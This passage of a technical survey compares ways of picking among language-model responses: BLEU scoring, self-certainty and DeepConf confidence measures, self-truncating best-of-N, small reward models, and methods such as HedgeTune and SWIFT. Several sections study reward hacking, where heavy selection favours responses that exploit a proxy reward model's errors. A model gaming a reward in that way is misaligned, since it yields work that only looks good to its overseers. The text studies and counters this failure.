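| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |

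The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would make the gap between it and BLEU even smaller. An average of BLEU and a reward model matched human judgments more often than either alone, which suggests that their errors differ.

How well BLEU works depends heavily on the reference. With a reference from a very small model, it did worse than counting words. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues think that so many unmatched phrases obscure the useful ones.

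One of the paper's examples asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The response with a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion got a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other response got 0.10. BLEU can detect correct facts and formats when they have a standard wording. It did poorly in mathematics, where correct solutions can be written in very different ways.

### Why BLEU suits training better than filtering

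Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the training reward. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average BLEU scores more likely. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 on four benchmarks before training and 44.6 after it, compared with 45.9 when trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model instead. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which. They judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

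Much of the benefit may come from the references. When Chang and colleagues trained the same model to imitate the references directly, for the same number of steps, it scored 45.8. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.7 with imitation and 33.8 with BLEU training.

A more basic problem with BLEU as a filter is that it needs a reference, a good response to the same request, before it can score anything. Its fastest version takes 0.8 milliseconds per response, about 48 times faster than the smaller reward model, but a developer who pays a strong model to write the reference could just send that to the user. In training, the developer pays for the references once (Claude's cost $237 for 50,000 prompts), and the trained model no longer needs them. A filter needs a new reference for every new request, unless one already exists, such as an approved answer to a common customer question.

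The agreement figures probably also overstate how well BLEU would work as a filter. Under the normal model, agreement on 74% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69, which is nearly enough to get 90% of the available gain when keeping four out of 128. But Chang and colleagues left out pairs that people had judged as ties, and the responses in Chatbot Arena pairs normally come from two different models. A filter has to rank responses from the same model, which are more alike. A filter's mistakes also reach the user directly, whereas random errors in training partly cancel over thousands of prompts.

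### Self-certainty

CARDS uses the response model's next-token probabilities to find natural breaks in the text. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, turn the same probabilities into a score for the whole response:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) × Σ log(V × p)

The sum runs over all n tokens in the response and, at each position, all V tokens in the vocabulary, where p is the probability of each vocabulary token. The result is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution, where every token is equally likely, and the model's distribution.

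Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the score at that position is 2.08. If they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.12, and if all four are 0.25, it is 0. The response model has already computed the probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. It requires access to the probabilities of all tokens, which developers running an open model have but API customers usually don't.

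A simpler measure, the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose, did worse. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it often gave high scores to responses that contained no answer. Some of these stopped early or repeated themselves, and repeated text is very predictable. The simpler measure also tended to rise with the length of the response, while self-certainty did not. This shows only that ordinary long responses have no advantage in self-certainty. Kang and colleagues go further and conclude that a model can't raise its self-certainty with long, meaningless reasoning, but nothing in their test rewarded the model for raising it.

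The table shows accuracy with 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and predicting the output of short programs (CRUXEval).

| How the program chooses the answer | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response with a usable answer | 82.08 | 49.09 | 42.93 |
| Response with the highest self-certainty | 88.90 | 56.70 | 45.83 |
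| Majority vote | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

Choosing the most confident response was clearly better than taking the first, but it achieved only 39% to 77% of the gain from a majority vote. Voting needs neither probabilities nor a reward model, so confidence is most useful where voting is impossible or as a small addition to a vote.

The last row combines the two. The program ranks the responses by self-certainty, and the response in place r gets

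votes = (N − r + 1)^p

where p controls how much the ranking matters. Suppose five responses answer the February question. The two most confident say 29, and the other three say 28. A plain vote, with p = 0, picks 28 by three to two. With p = 1 the responses get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 29 wins by nine to six. With p = 0.3 the ranking has too little weight and 28 wins again. Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for up to 16 responses and 1.2 for 32 or more. At best, the weighting added 0.7 percentage points to the majority vote in the table.

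### Stopping a response when confidence falls

A response can contain one serious mistake among thousands of confident tokens, and an average will hide it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *Deep Think with Confidence*, or DeepConf, around the weakest stretch of a response instead. Their measure of confidence at one position is

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens. The minus sign means that confidence is high when the alternatives are very unlikely. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.08, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

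Suppose this measure is 3 at every predictable word in the February responses, but 2 at "29" in Response A and 1 at "28" in Response B, where the model has to recall a fact. Response A then averages 2.88 and Response B averages 2.92. Ranking by the average puts the wrong response first because Response B's padding dilutes the low value at "28". The lowest average over any four consecutive words is 2.75 for Response A and 2.50 for Response B, so ranking by that puts the correct response first.

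DeepConf applies the same idea to long reasoning, using windows of 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues noticed that confidence often drops sharply where a model writes words such as "wait" and "however" over and over, and that errors tend to follow. The method works in five steps:

1. The response model writes 16 complete responses, and the program records the lowest window average in each.
2. The program sets a threshold that the best 10% of these responses would pass (the strict setting) or the best 90% (the lenient setting).
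3. The response model writes more responses, and the program stops any whose current window falls below the threshold.
4. The surviving responses vote on the answer, with each vote weighted by confidence.
5. The program finishes when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or when it reaches its limit of 512 responses.

The table compares DeepConf with a plain vote among 512 complete responses on sets of competition mathematics problems. Each DeepConf cell gives the tokens saved, then the accuracy.

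| Model and competition | Plain vote | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 59.0%, 86.7% | 77.9%, 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 23.5%, 70.0% | 64.4%, 77.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 33.7%, 80.2% | 52.9%, 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 37.1%, 93.3% | 55.7%, 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 56.0%, 97.0% | 84.7%, 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 32.0%, 93.0% | 76.2%, 92.0% |

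Across the 12 combinations of model and competition, the strict setting saved between 43.8% and 84.7% of the tokens. It raised accuracy in eight combinations, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. But the problem sets are small. HMMT has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and all three drops in accuracy were smaller than that. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times, but with the same problems and the same stored responses.

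The paper's abstract reports the 84.7% saving alongside 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025, but these figures come from different versions of the method. The version with 99.9% accuracy generated all 512 responses in full and filtered them afterwards, so it saved nothing. The version that saved 84.7% had an accuracy of 97.9%.

Part of the saving comes from step 5, which ends the process once the answers agree, rather than from confidence. The lenient setting saved up to 59% of the tokens, but it stops only about a tenth of the responses early, which can't save much more than a tenth of the tokens. Most of its saving must therefore come from step 5. A developer could use that rule with a plain vote and no confidence score.

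DeepConf also needs many responses to be worthwhile. It always generates the first 16 in full, so a developer who wants 32 can save at most about half the tokens. In the strict setting, the threshold depends on only the one or two most confident of those 16, which makes it sensitive to chance.

The window must also suit the length of the text. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cut it to 64 tokens for the shorter solutions to school mathematics problems. DeepConf's original window is 2,048 tokens, which is longer than many ordinary chat responses. For those responses, DeepConf would only be able to use the average confidence over the whole text.

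### Choosing one response after a few dozen tokens

*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents self-truncating best-of-N, which stops all but one response almost as soon as they begin to differ. It scores the agreement between responses instead of the confidence of each one. The idea comes from majority voting, where an answer is more likely to be right if several lines of reasoning reach it independently.

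Early in a response there is no answer to compare, so the method compares the model's internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token. Averaging these lists over the tokens so far gives one list per layer, h₀ to h_L. The method reduces them to a single number:

F = (1/L) × Σ [distance(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)/distance(h₀, h_L) − angle(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)/angle(h₀, h_L)]

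This describes the path that the state takes through the layers, using how far it moves and how much it turns at each step. The program then works as follows:

1. Generate N responses until no two are identical.
2. For that token and each of the next 20, compute F for every response and pick the response with the smallest average squared difference from the others.
3. Finish the response that was the pick most often, and stop the rest.

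In the paper's example, five responses all differ from one another by token 18, so the method chooses one at token 38, and that response ends up 359 tokens long. The five openings take 190 tokens and the rest of the chosen response takes 321, for a total of 511. Five full responses of the same length would take 1,795, so the method generates 72% fewer tokens.

Picking the response with the smallest average squared difference is the same as picking the one whose F is closest to the average F of all the responses. If four responses have values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0, the average is 1.325 and the program picks the third. The method favours the most typical response. It needs at least three candidates, because with only Responses A and B, each is equally far from the other and they tie.

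Wang and colleagues report that the method halves the waiting time and, with ten or more responses, cuts the memory they occupy by over 90%. The memory figure is slightly too high because their formula assumes that the program drops the other responses as soon as they all differ, but the program keeps them for another 20 tokens. With 20 responses and the lengths in their example, the formula gives a 95% reduction, while a full count that includes those 20 tokens gives 89%.

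They also report that the responses are as good as those from full best-of-N on mathematics, general knowledge, summaries and everyday instructions. This is surprising so early in the response. By the square-root formula from the previous section, a response's score after 38 of 359 tokens has a correlation of only 0.33 with its final score, so choosing at that point should give at most a third of the available gain. The method may do better in mathematics, where the first sentence often commits the model to one way of solving the problem.

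### When the model is confidently wrong

If the model is wrong about February, the word "28" may have a confidence of 3 instead of 1. Response B's average and lowest stretch are then both 3, and it scores higher than Response A on both measures. The probabilities can't expose the mistake because they come from the model that made it.

Strict filtering by confidence lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT. A plain vote among 512 complete responses was right 92.9% of the time. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of responses that were most confident in their final 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell to 88.9%. When they kept the most confident 90%, it stayed at 92.9%. They attribute such losses to overconfidence on problems the model gets wrong, and recommend keeping 90% when this is a risk.

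A strict confidence filter can overturn a majority vote more easily than a lenient one. Suppose 307 of 512 responses give the right answer and 205 give the same wrong one. A strict filter keeps 51 responses. If the wrong responses tend to be more confident, it might keep 31 wrong and 20 right, so the wrong answer would win. A lenient filter removes only 51. Even if all 51 were right, the right answer would still win by 256 to 205, as long as all votes count equally. A filter that keeps 90% of the responses can overturn a plain vote only if the lead is no more than about 10% of the responses.

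Some ways of using confidence get less accurate as the number of responses grows. On MATH, Kang and colleagues averaged the self-certainty of all the responses that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest average. Accuracy fell from 46.92% with eight responses to 32.94% with 64, compared with 49.09% from taking the first usable answer. When only one response gives an answer, that answer's average is a single score, which varies far more than an average of 20 scores. With 64 responses there are more of these single-response answers, and one of them often happens to have the highest score.

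Agreement has the same weakness. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, self-truncating best-of-N will tend to pick a response that contains it. A separate reward model may at least have learned from different data.

### Requests without one right answer

Confidence works best as a score when a problem has one right answer and the model can usually reach it. A mistake in a calculation tends to produce steps that don't fit together, and the model's confidence in what comes next falls. In Kang and colleagues' quadratic equation example, an early mistake lowered self-certainty for the steps that followed, even though those steps contained no errors.

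This connection fails for open-ended requests, which have many good continuations. If four words would be equally good at the start of a story, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a self-certainty of 0 in the four-token example above, while a model that nearly always begins with the same cliché scores 2.08. Low confidence here means only that the model has several good options, so a filter that rejects low confidence will favour stock phrases.

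Kang and colleagues describe self-certainty as suitable for open-ended tasks, but they tested this on writing computer programs. Choosing by self-certainty did better than always taking the most likely token, and it improved with more responses to choose from. Programs that differ in every line can still pass the same tests, so the task is open-ended only in how the answer is written. The result is little evidence of how well self-certainty works for advice or creative writing.

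Wang and colleagues' tests come closer, since they include news summaries and everyday instructions. The typical response that their method picks may be adequate for such requests. But on these tasks they compared it with ArmoRM, a reward model that chose the bolded version of a response 98% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Matching ArmoRM's choices therefore isn't strong evidence of quality.

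The problem is greater when a request involves values. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. A response that calls it a personal decision and suggests talking to a professional uses predictable language, so it would probably get a high confidence score. A response that weighs the parent's wishes against the family's finances has more places where several next words are plausible, so it would probably score lower. Confidence also doesn't depend on what the user wants. HIA can select a brief response for one user and a detailed one for another, but a confidence score would rank the same candidates in the same order for both.

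## Small reward models under heavy selection

A small reward model takes little computation to run, and unlike a confidence score, it can learn what people want. But the more candidates it scores, the more likely the winner is to be a response it scores too highly. How many candidates it can safely choose among depends on its size, its training data and how the program uses its scores.

### A large reward model in place of people

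*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested small reward models under heavy selection in 2022. Human judgements of so many responses would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model then picked the best of N responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter response model, and the large reward model scored the chosen response. All of these were GPT-3 models, so the numbers are dated, but later studies still copy the design.

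On average, the reference score rose with N and then fell. The researchers fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over a single response and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the responses from the ones the model would ordinarily give. For best-of-N the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The researchers chose this curve using results up to N = 1,000, and then used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, which it did well.

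The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. At N = 1,000 the divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d, its square root, is 2.43. At N = 60,000, d is 3.16, so 60 times as many responses increase the distance by just 30%.

The table applies the formula to two hypothetical reward models, one whose gain peaks at N = 16 and another whose gain peaks at N = 1,000. Each entry is a percentage of that model's peak gain.

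| Responses N | Distance d | Peak at 16 | Peak at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 83% | 55% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 100% | 80% |
| 128 | 1.96 | 80% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 37% | 100% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −78% | 91% |

The peak is broad, so a developer only needs to find roughly the right N. Doubling or halving N from 16 reduces the first model's gain by less than 4%. But at N = 60,000, the first model picks responses that are worse than a single random one.

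Results on individual questions are less orderly. The paper lists the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses N | Winner | Small model's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
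| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model had selected the right answer by N = 10, but it selected a tornado instead at larger N. The last row also shows a weakness of the design. The experiment measures how far small models depart from a larger reference model, but the reference model also makes mistakes, such as ranking the pothole above the sponge.

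### Size and training data

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger N. The researchers think β mostly reflects responses unlike those in the training data, and that larger models handle these better. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. The trend has a lower limit, and the researchers left out two models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they were hardly better than chance.

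More training data also raised the reference score and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 labelled pairs. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same pairs again barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. One pass through 2,000 pairs lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different pairs lowered it to 0.655. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study did not find an explicit law for the amount of data, so there is no formula for how many labels a developer needs before trying a larger N.

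A better response model doesn't move the limit much. When the researchers repeated the test with a 6-billion-parameter response model, the reference score peaked at almost the same distance. This model gained less from selection because its ordinary responses were already better.

### Limiting how much a rare response can gain

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with two competing terms. With rewards from 0 to 1, and ignoring constant factors, the expected shortfall from an ideal way of responding is at most

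C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the response model's ordinary responses. C is the coverage, which measures how rarely the response model produces ideal responses. If the response model answers a question correctly a tenth of the time, C is about 10. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one with a badly inflated score.

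The best N balances the two terms. Ignoring the logarithm, cutting ε to an eighth makes the best N four times as large and the shortfall a quarter as large. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N lets best-of-N improve on this scaling in the worst case. No method could do better than a shortfall proportional to ε, which would fall to an eighth when ε does.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches that limit up to a constant factor. It has a caution setting, here called b, and works as follows:

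1. The response model generates N responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program finds the cutoff at which the responses' average excess over it is exactly b, counting responses below the cutoff as zero.
3. It goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its excess. The first one accepted goes to the user. If it accepts none, the user gets one more response, whatever its score.

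Suppose the response model gives four responses equally often, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.65, and the program returns the first response 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. With b = 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.33, and the program returns the first three responses 47%, 39% and 14% of the time but still never returns the last. With b = 0.025, it always returns the first, as best-of-N would with enough responses.

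InferenceTimePessimism works because it limits how much selection can favour a rare response. With scores from 0 to 1, it can make any response at most about 1/b times as likely as it was before selection. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-1,000 returns such a response 63% of the time. With b = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism does so at most about 1% of the time, however many responses it draws.

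Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Each table cell gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single response, first for best-of-N and then for InferenceTimePessimism.

| Questions | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (listed as 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −5.6 → 0.9 | 4.1 → 5.6 | 12.1 → 12.0 | 13.1 → 12.4 |
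| College-style subjects (MMLU) | −5.6 → −0.7 | 7.6 → 14.3 | 25.4 → 24.5 | 16.2 → 21.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 3.3 → 3.4 | 15.4 → 18.4 | 41.7 → 41.5 | 21.7 → 26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single response on two of the three sets. Caution prevented most of the damage but left almost no gain, so it can't make a poor reward model useful. Caution made no real difference with the 3-billion-parameter model. That model also beat the largest one on two of the three sets, so size is clearly not the only thing that matters.

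The setup of the comparison favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues report results for the best b in each case but hold best-of-N at 8,192 responses, far more than most developers would use. A well-chosen smaller N might have done just as well, since their own theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are here. Most of the differences are also within the margins of error, which are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other sets. The largest clear difference is on GSM8K with OASST.

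In practice, b is easier to set safely. For a fixed b, the guaranteed quality doesn't fall as N grows, so a developer can raise N as far as the budget allows. But the ideal b depends on ε and C, and developers seldom know either.

### Choosing how hard to select

A developer can instead keep ordinary best-of-N and look for the N at which quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure for finding that N.

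Let u be a response's percentile by the cheap score, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the true quality of a response is u − ½u²⁰. Quality then follows the cheap score closely up to about the 89th percentile and falls after that, down to 0.5 at the very top. The expected quality of the winner is

N/(N + 1) − N/(2(N + 20))

Average quality is 0.48 for a single response, peaks at 0.75 when N is 8, and falls to 0.72 at N = 16 and 0.56 at N = 128. HedgeTune finds this kind of peak from a sample of responses that have both a cheap score and a reference score. It converts the cheap scores to percentiles, estimates how average quality changes with N, and solves for the N at which that change is zero. The developer pays for the reference scores once and could get them from an LLM judge.

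The procedure relies on quality having only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, average quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as selection gets heavier. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, though the theorem also allows quality to keep improving indefinitely.

The theorem as stated is too general. If we add ½u²⁰⁰⁰ to the quality in the example, so that the very highest scores belong to excellent responses, the winner's expected quality is 0.75 at N = 8, 0.59 at N = 128 and 0.92 at N = 10,000. Expected quality rises, falls and then rises again as N grows, although the example meets all the theorem's conditions. The conclusion holds for best-of-N when quality itself rises and then falls just once as the cheap score increases. A developer who finds one turning point should therefore check a few larger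 values of N before choosing one.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws the winner at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is purely random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. In a third version, best-of-Poisson, the number of responses is random and the developer sets its average. Softer selection limits the harm from a large N, but the developer still has to generate all N responses. If quality peaks at N = 8, generating only eight responses takes less compute than softening the selection over a larger set.

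In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and deliberately made true quality fall as the proxy score rose among the top-scoring responses. When they reversed the top 5% this way, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. This shows that the tuning works when the failure is of the expected kind, but the test doesn't measure how common such failures are.

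The other test used trained reward models of only 44 million parameters. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs to train these models, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. The small models then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some runs showed the familiar rise and fall, and HedgeTune found the peak. When the small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which makes no use of the small model's scores.

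All of this tuning finds one setting for a collection of prompts, but the right N may be 4 for one request and 400 for another. Huang and colleagues warn that a developer may have no way to find the limit for an individual prompt.

### Restricting or steering the candidates

If the worst errors lie in rare responses, a program can also remove those responses before it looks at their scores. Best-of-majority, a method from Di and colleagues, keeps only answers that appear often among the N responses, then returns the k with the highest rewards. In their worst-case bound for best-of-N, the shortfall grows with √(N/k). They prove an upper bound for best-of-majority that depends on √(C/k) instead, so generating more responses no longer weakens the guarantee. The method also beat majority voting and best-of-N in their tests on mathematics problems. However, it requires answers that repeat, and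 two essays or pieces of advice almost never match.

Lin and Zhang (2026) raise a different objection to selection in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. Best-of-N can't return anything better than the best response the model generates, and an imperfect reward model may not score that response highest. Their method, GGRO, changes the text during generation. Like CARDS, it monitors next-token entropy, and it treats high uncertainty as a sign that the response may be going wrong. It then inserts a few "nudging tokens", which it finds by calculating how changes to the text would affect the reward model's score.

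Lin and Zhang report that GGRO improves safety, helpfulness and reasoning with little extra computation, and that it is more resistant to reward hacking. The last claim is surprising because the nudges come from the same imperfect reward model that leads to reward hacking in best-of-N. GGRO may be more resistant because it intervenes in only a few places, which gives the reward model less influence than when it picks the highest-scoring of thousands of responses. If so, more frequent nudges would reduce this resistance.

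### Reading the response model's hidden states

These remedies all leave the small reward model as it is. Another approach is to give it better evidence. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) score responses from the response model's hidden states, the internal numbers that self-truncating best-of-N also uses, instead of from the text.

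They first tested whether the hidden states contain enough information to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states over each of 3,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems and fitted a linear classifier to predict correctness. It was right about 80% of the time at every layer. Part of that accuracy may come from telling easy problems from hard ones, as with other results measured across many prompts.

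Their reward model, SWIFT, is almost as simple. For each token t it joins the states from all layers into one list and computes two weighted sums. One is a reward rₜ for the token, and the other, after the σ function from the Bradley-Terry formula, is a weight gₜ between 0 and 1. The score of the response is the weighted average

R = Σ gₜrₜ / Σ gₜ

If a response has three tokens with rewards of 1, 1 and −2 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, its score is −1.4, although the plain average of the rewards is 0. SWIFT can therefore let a single token largely determine the score, which the average confidence of a response can't do.

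Llama-3.1-8B has 33 sets of hidden states, counting the initial one, with 4,096 numbers in each. The reward model has two weights for each number, or about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% as many as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model. Scoring takes almost no computation because the response model has already produced the states. Training used 6,000 problems from each dataset, with eight solutions per problem, each marked right or wrong.

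The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three response models and over best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. Eurus-7B is an ordinary reward model. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned it on the same kind of data as SWIFT.

| Dataset | Best of six existing reward models | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
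| Algebra word problems (AQuA-RAT) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

The fine-tuned model is the fairest comparison because it was also trained on solutions written by these response models. SWIFT beats it by 0.6 to 8 points. The hidden states seem to hold information that is hard to get from the text, though with 500 test problems in each dataset, the smallest lead could be due to chance.

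Training data can matter more than size or access to hidden states. The next table shows accuracy on the algebra problems with Ministral-8B as the response model. With a single response, Ministral-8B solved 56.6% of the problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| Eurus-7B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
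| SWIFT | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

Before fine-tuning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters did worse than random choice with only four candidates, and it cut accuracy by more than half with 64. After fine-tuning, the same model was useful and its accuracy stayed level. Overoptimisation can therefore happen without a tiny reward model or thousands of responses when the reward model hasn't been trained on responses like those it scores.

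SWIFT mostly kept improving up to 64 responses, but on MATH with the smallest response model, it fell from 54.6% at best-of-16 to 53.6% at best-of-64. Guo and colleagues don't report results for hundreds or thousands of responses, where a peak like the one from 2022 might appear.

Majority voting is also a strong alternative on these problems. With 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT raised accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 62.6%. In Kang and colleagues' tests with the same response model, majority voting raised it from 49.1% to 63.4%. The test problems and settings differ, but SWIFT has no obvious advantage where voting is possible. It would be more useful for requests without a single short answer, but its training data would then need labels other than right or wrong. Guo and colleagues tested it only on tasks with checkable answers.

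SWIFT also needs retraining for each response model and access to hidden states, which most commercial APIs don't reveal. A version that uses only the model's raw next-token scores averaged 52.8% on MATH, almost five points below the full version but about level with the best existing reward model. Where hidden states are available, a few layers may be enough. With four of Llama-3.1-8B's 33 sets of hidden states, SWIFT averaged 74.5% accuracy on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% with all 33.

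Because SWIFT's score is an average over tokens, a program could compute it while the response is still being written and stop weak responses early. This might not work well, because the tokens with the most extreme weighted rewards in Guo and colleagues' examples include "answer", "boxed" (the command that marks a final result) and the end-of-response marker, which all tend to come late.

### Whether accuracy on pairs predicts success

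Developers usually compare reward models by how often they pick the better of two responses. This test takes far less work than running best-of-N but, like a correlation, it can hide mistakes among the best responses.

In the example with quality u − ½u²⁰, the score puts about 96% of random pairs in the right order, better than any real reward model discussed so far. Yet the average quality of the selected response peaks at N = 8, and by N = 128 more than two thirds of the gain is lost. Nearly all the score's mistakes involve responses near the top, which make up a small share of random pairs.

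Within one family of reward models, pair tests may still be a fair guide to performance under selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares reward models' loss on held-out pairs with the reference score at best-of-1,000. It reports weak evidence for the hypothesis that models with the same loss do equally well under selection, whether they owe that loss to their size or to their data. But all the models had the same design and were trained on the same judge's labels, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes.

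A reward model that works well in best-of-N selection for one response model may work poorly for another. On school mathematics with 64 responses per problem, the RLHFlow reward model was the best of the six existing ones for Ministral-8B, raising accuracy from 79.6% to 93.4%. For Llama-3.2-3B it was fifth of the six, raising accuracy from 53.0% to only 60.0%, while Skywork-Reward reached 85.2%. Both response models solved the same problems, so the difference must come from how they write their solutions. A single benchmark score for each reward model doesn't measure this difference. A developer can measure it by generating a few dozen responses to each of several hundred typical prompts, scoring them with both the small reward model and the reference score, and comparing the responses each ranks highest at the N the system will use.

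### Ensembles of small reward models

Several small reward models together may still use less computation than one large one. The simplest way to combine them is to average their scores, which helps if they make different mistakes. Under the normal model used earlier, suppose four reward models each have a correlation of 0.5 with the reference score. If their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.76, and a filter that keeps one candidate gains 51% more than it would with a single reward model. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.5, the average reaches only 0.59, and the filter gains 18% more.

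A more cautious method is to use the lowest of the scores, so that a response has to score well on every model. This works well against rare glitches. In the earlier example, where a glitch affects one score in 100, the chance that one model's glitches raise the score of at least one of 128 responses is 72%. With two models whose glitches are independent, the chance that any response has both scores raised is about 1%.

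Guo and colleagues tested combinations of SWIFT with ordinary reward models. Putting the scores on the same scale and averaging them improved accuracy on school mathematics and the algebra problems, but made little difference on MATH, where SWIFT was already well ahead. Picking the response that either model ranked highest gave similar results. That rule would probably do worse with many more candidates, because a mistakenly high score from either model is enough to get a response selected.

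SWIFT and an ordinary reward model use different evidence, so they have a good chance of making different mistakes. Small reward models trained on the same labels are much less likely to do so. The 2022 study cites substantial correlation between reward models as a reason its results might not transfer to real use, and Khalaf and colleagues list ensembles among the remedies that earlier researchers tried with mixed success. If the labels favour long responses, every model in the ensemble is likely to learn that preference, and taking the average or lowest score will not remove it.
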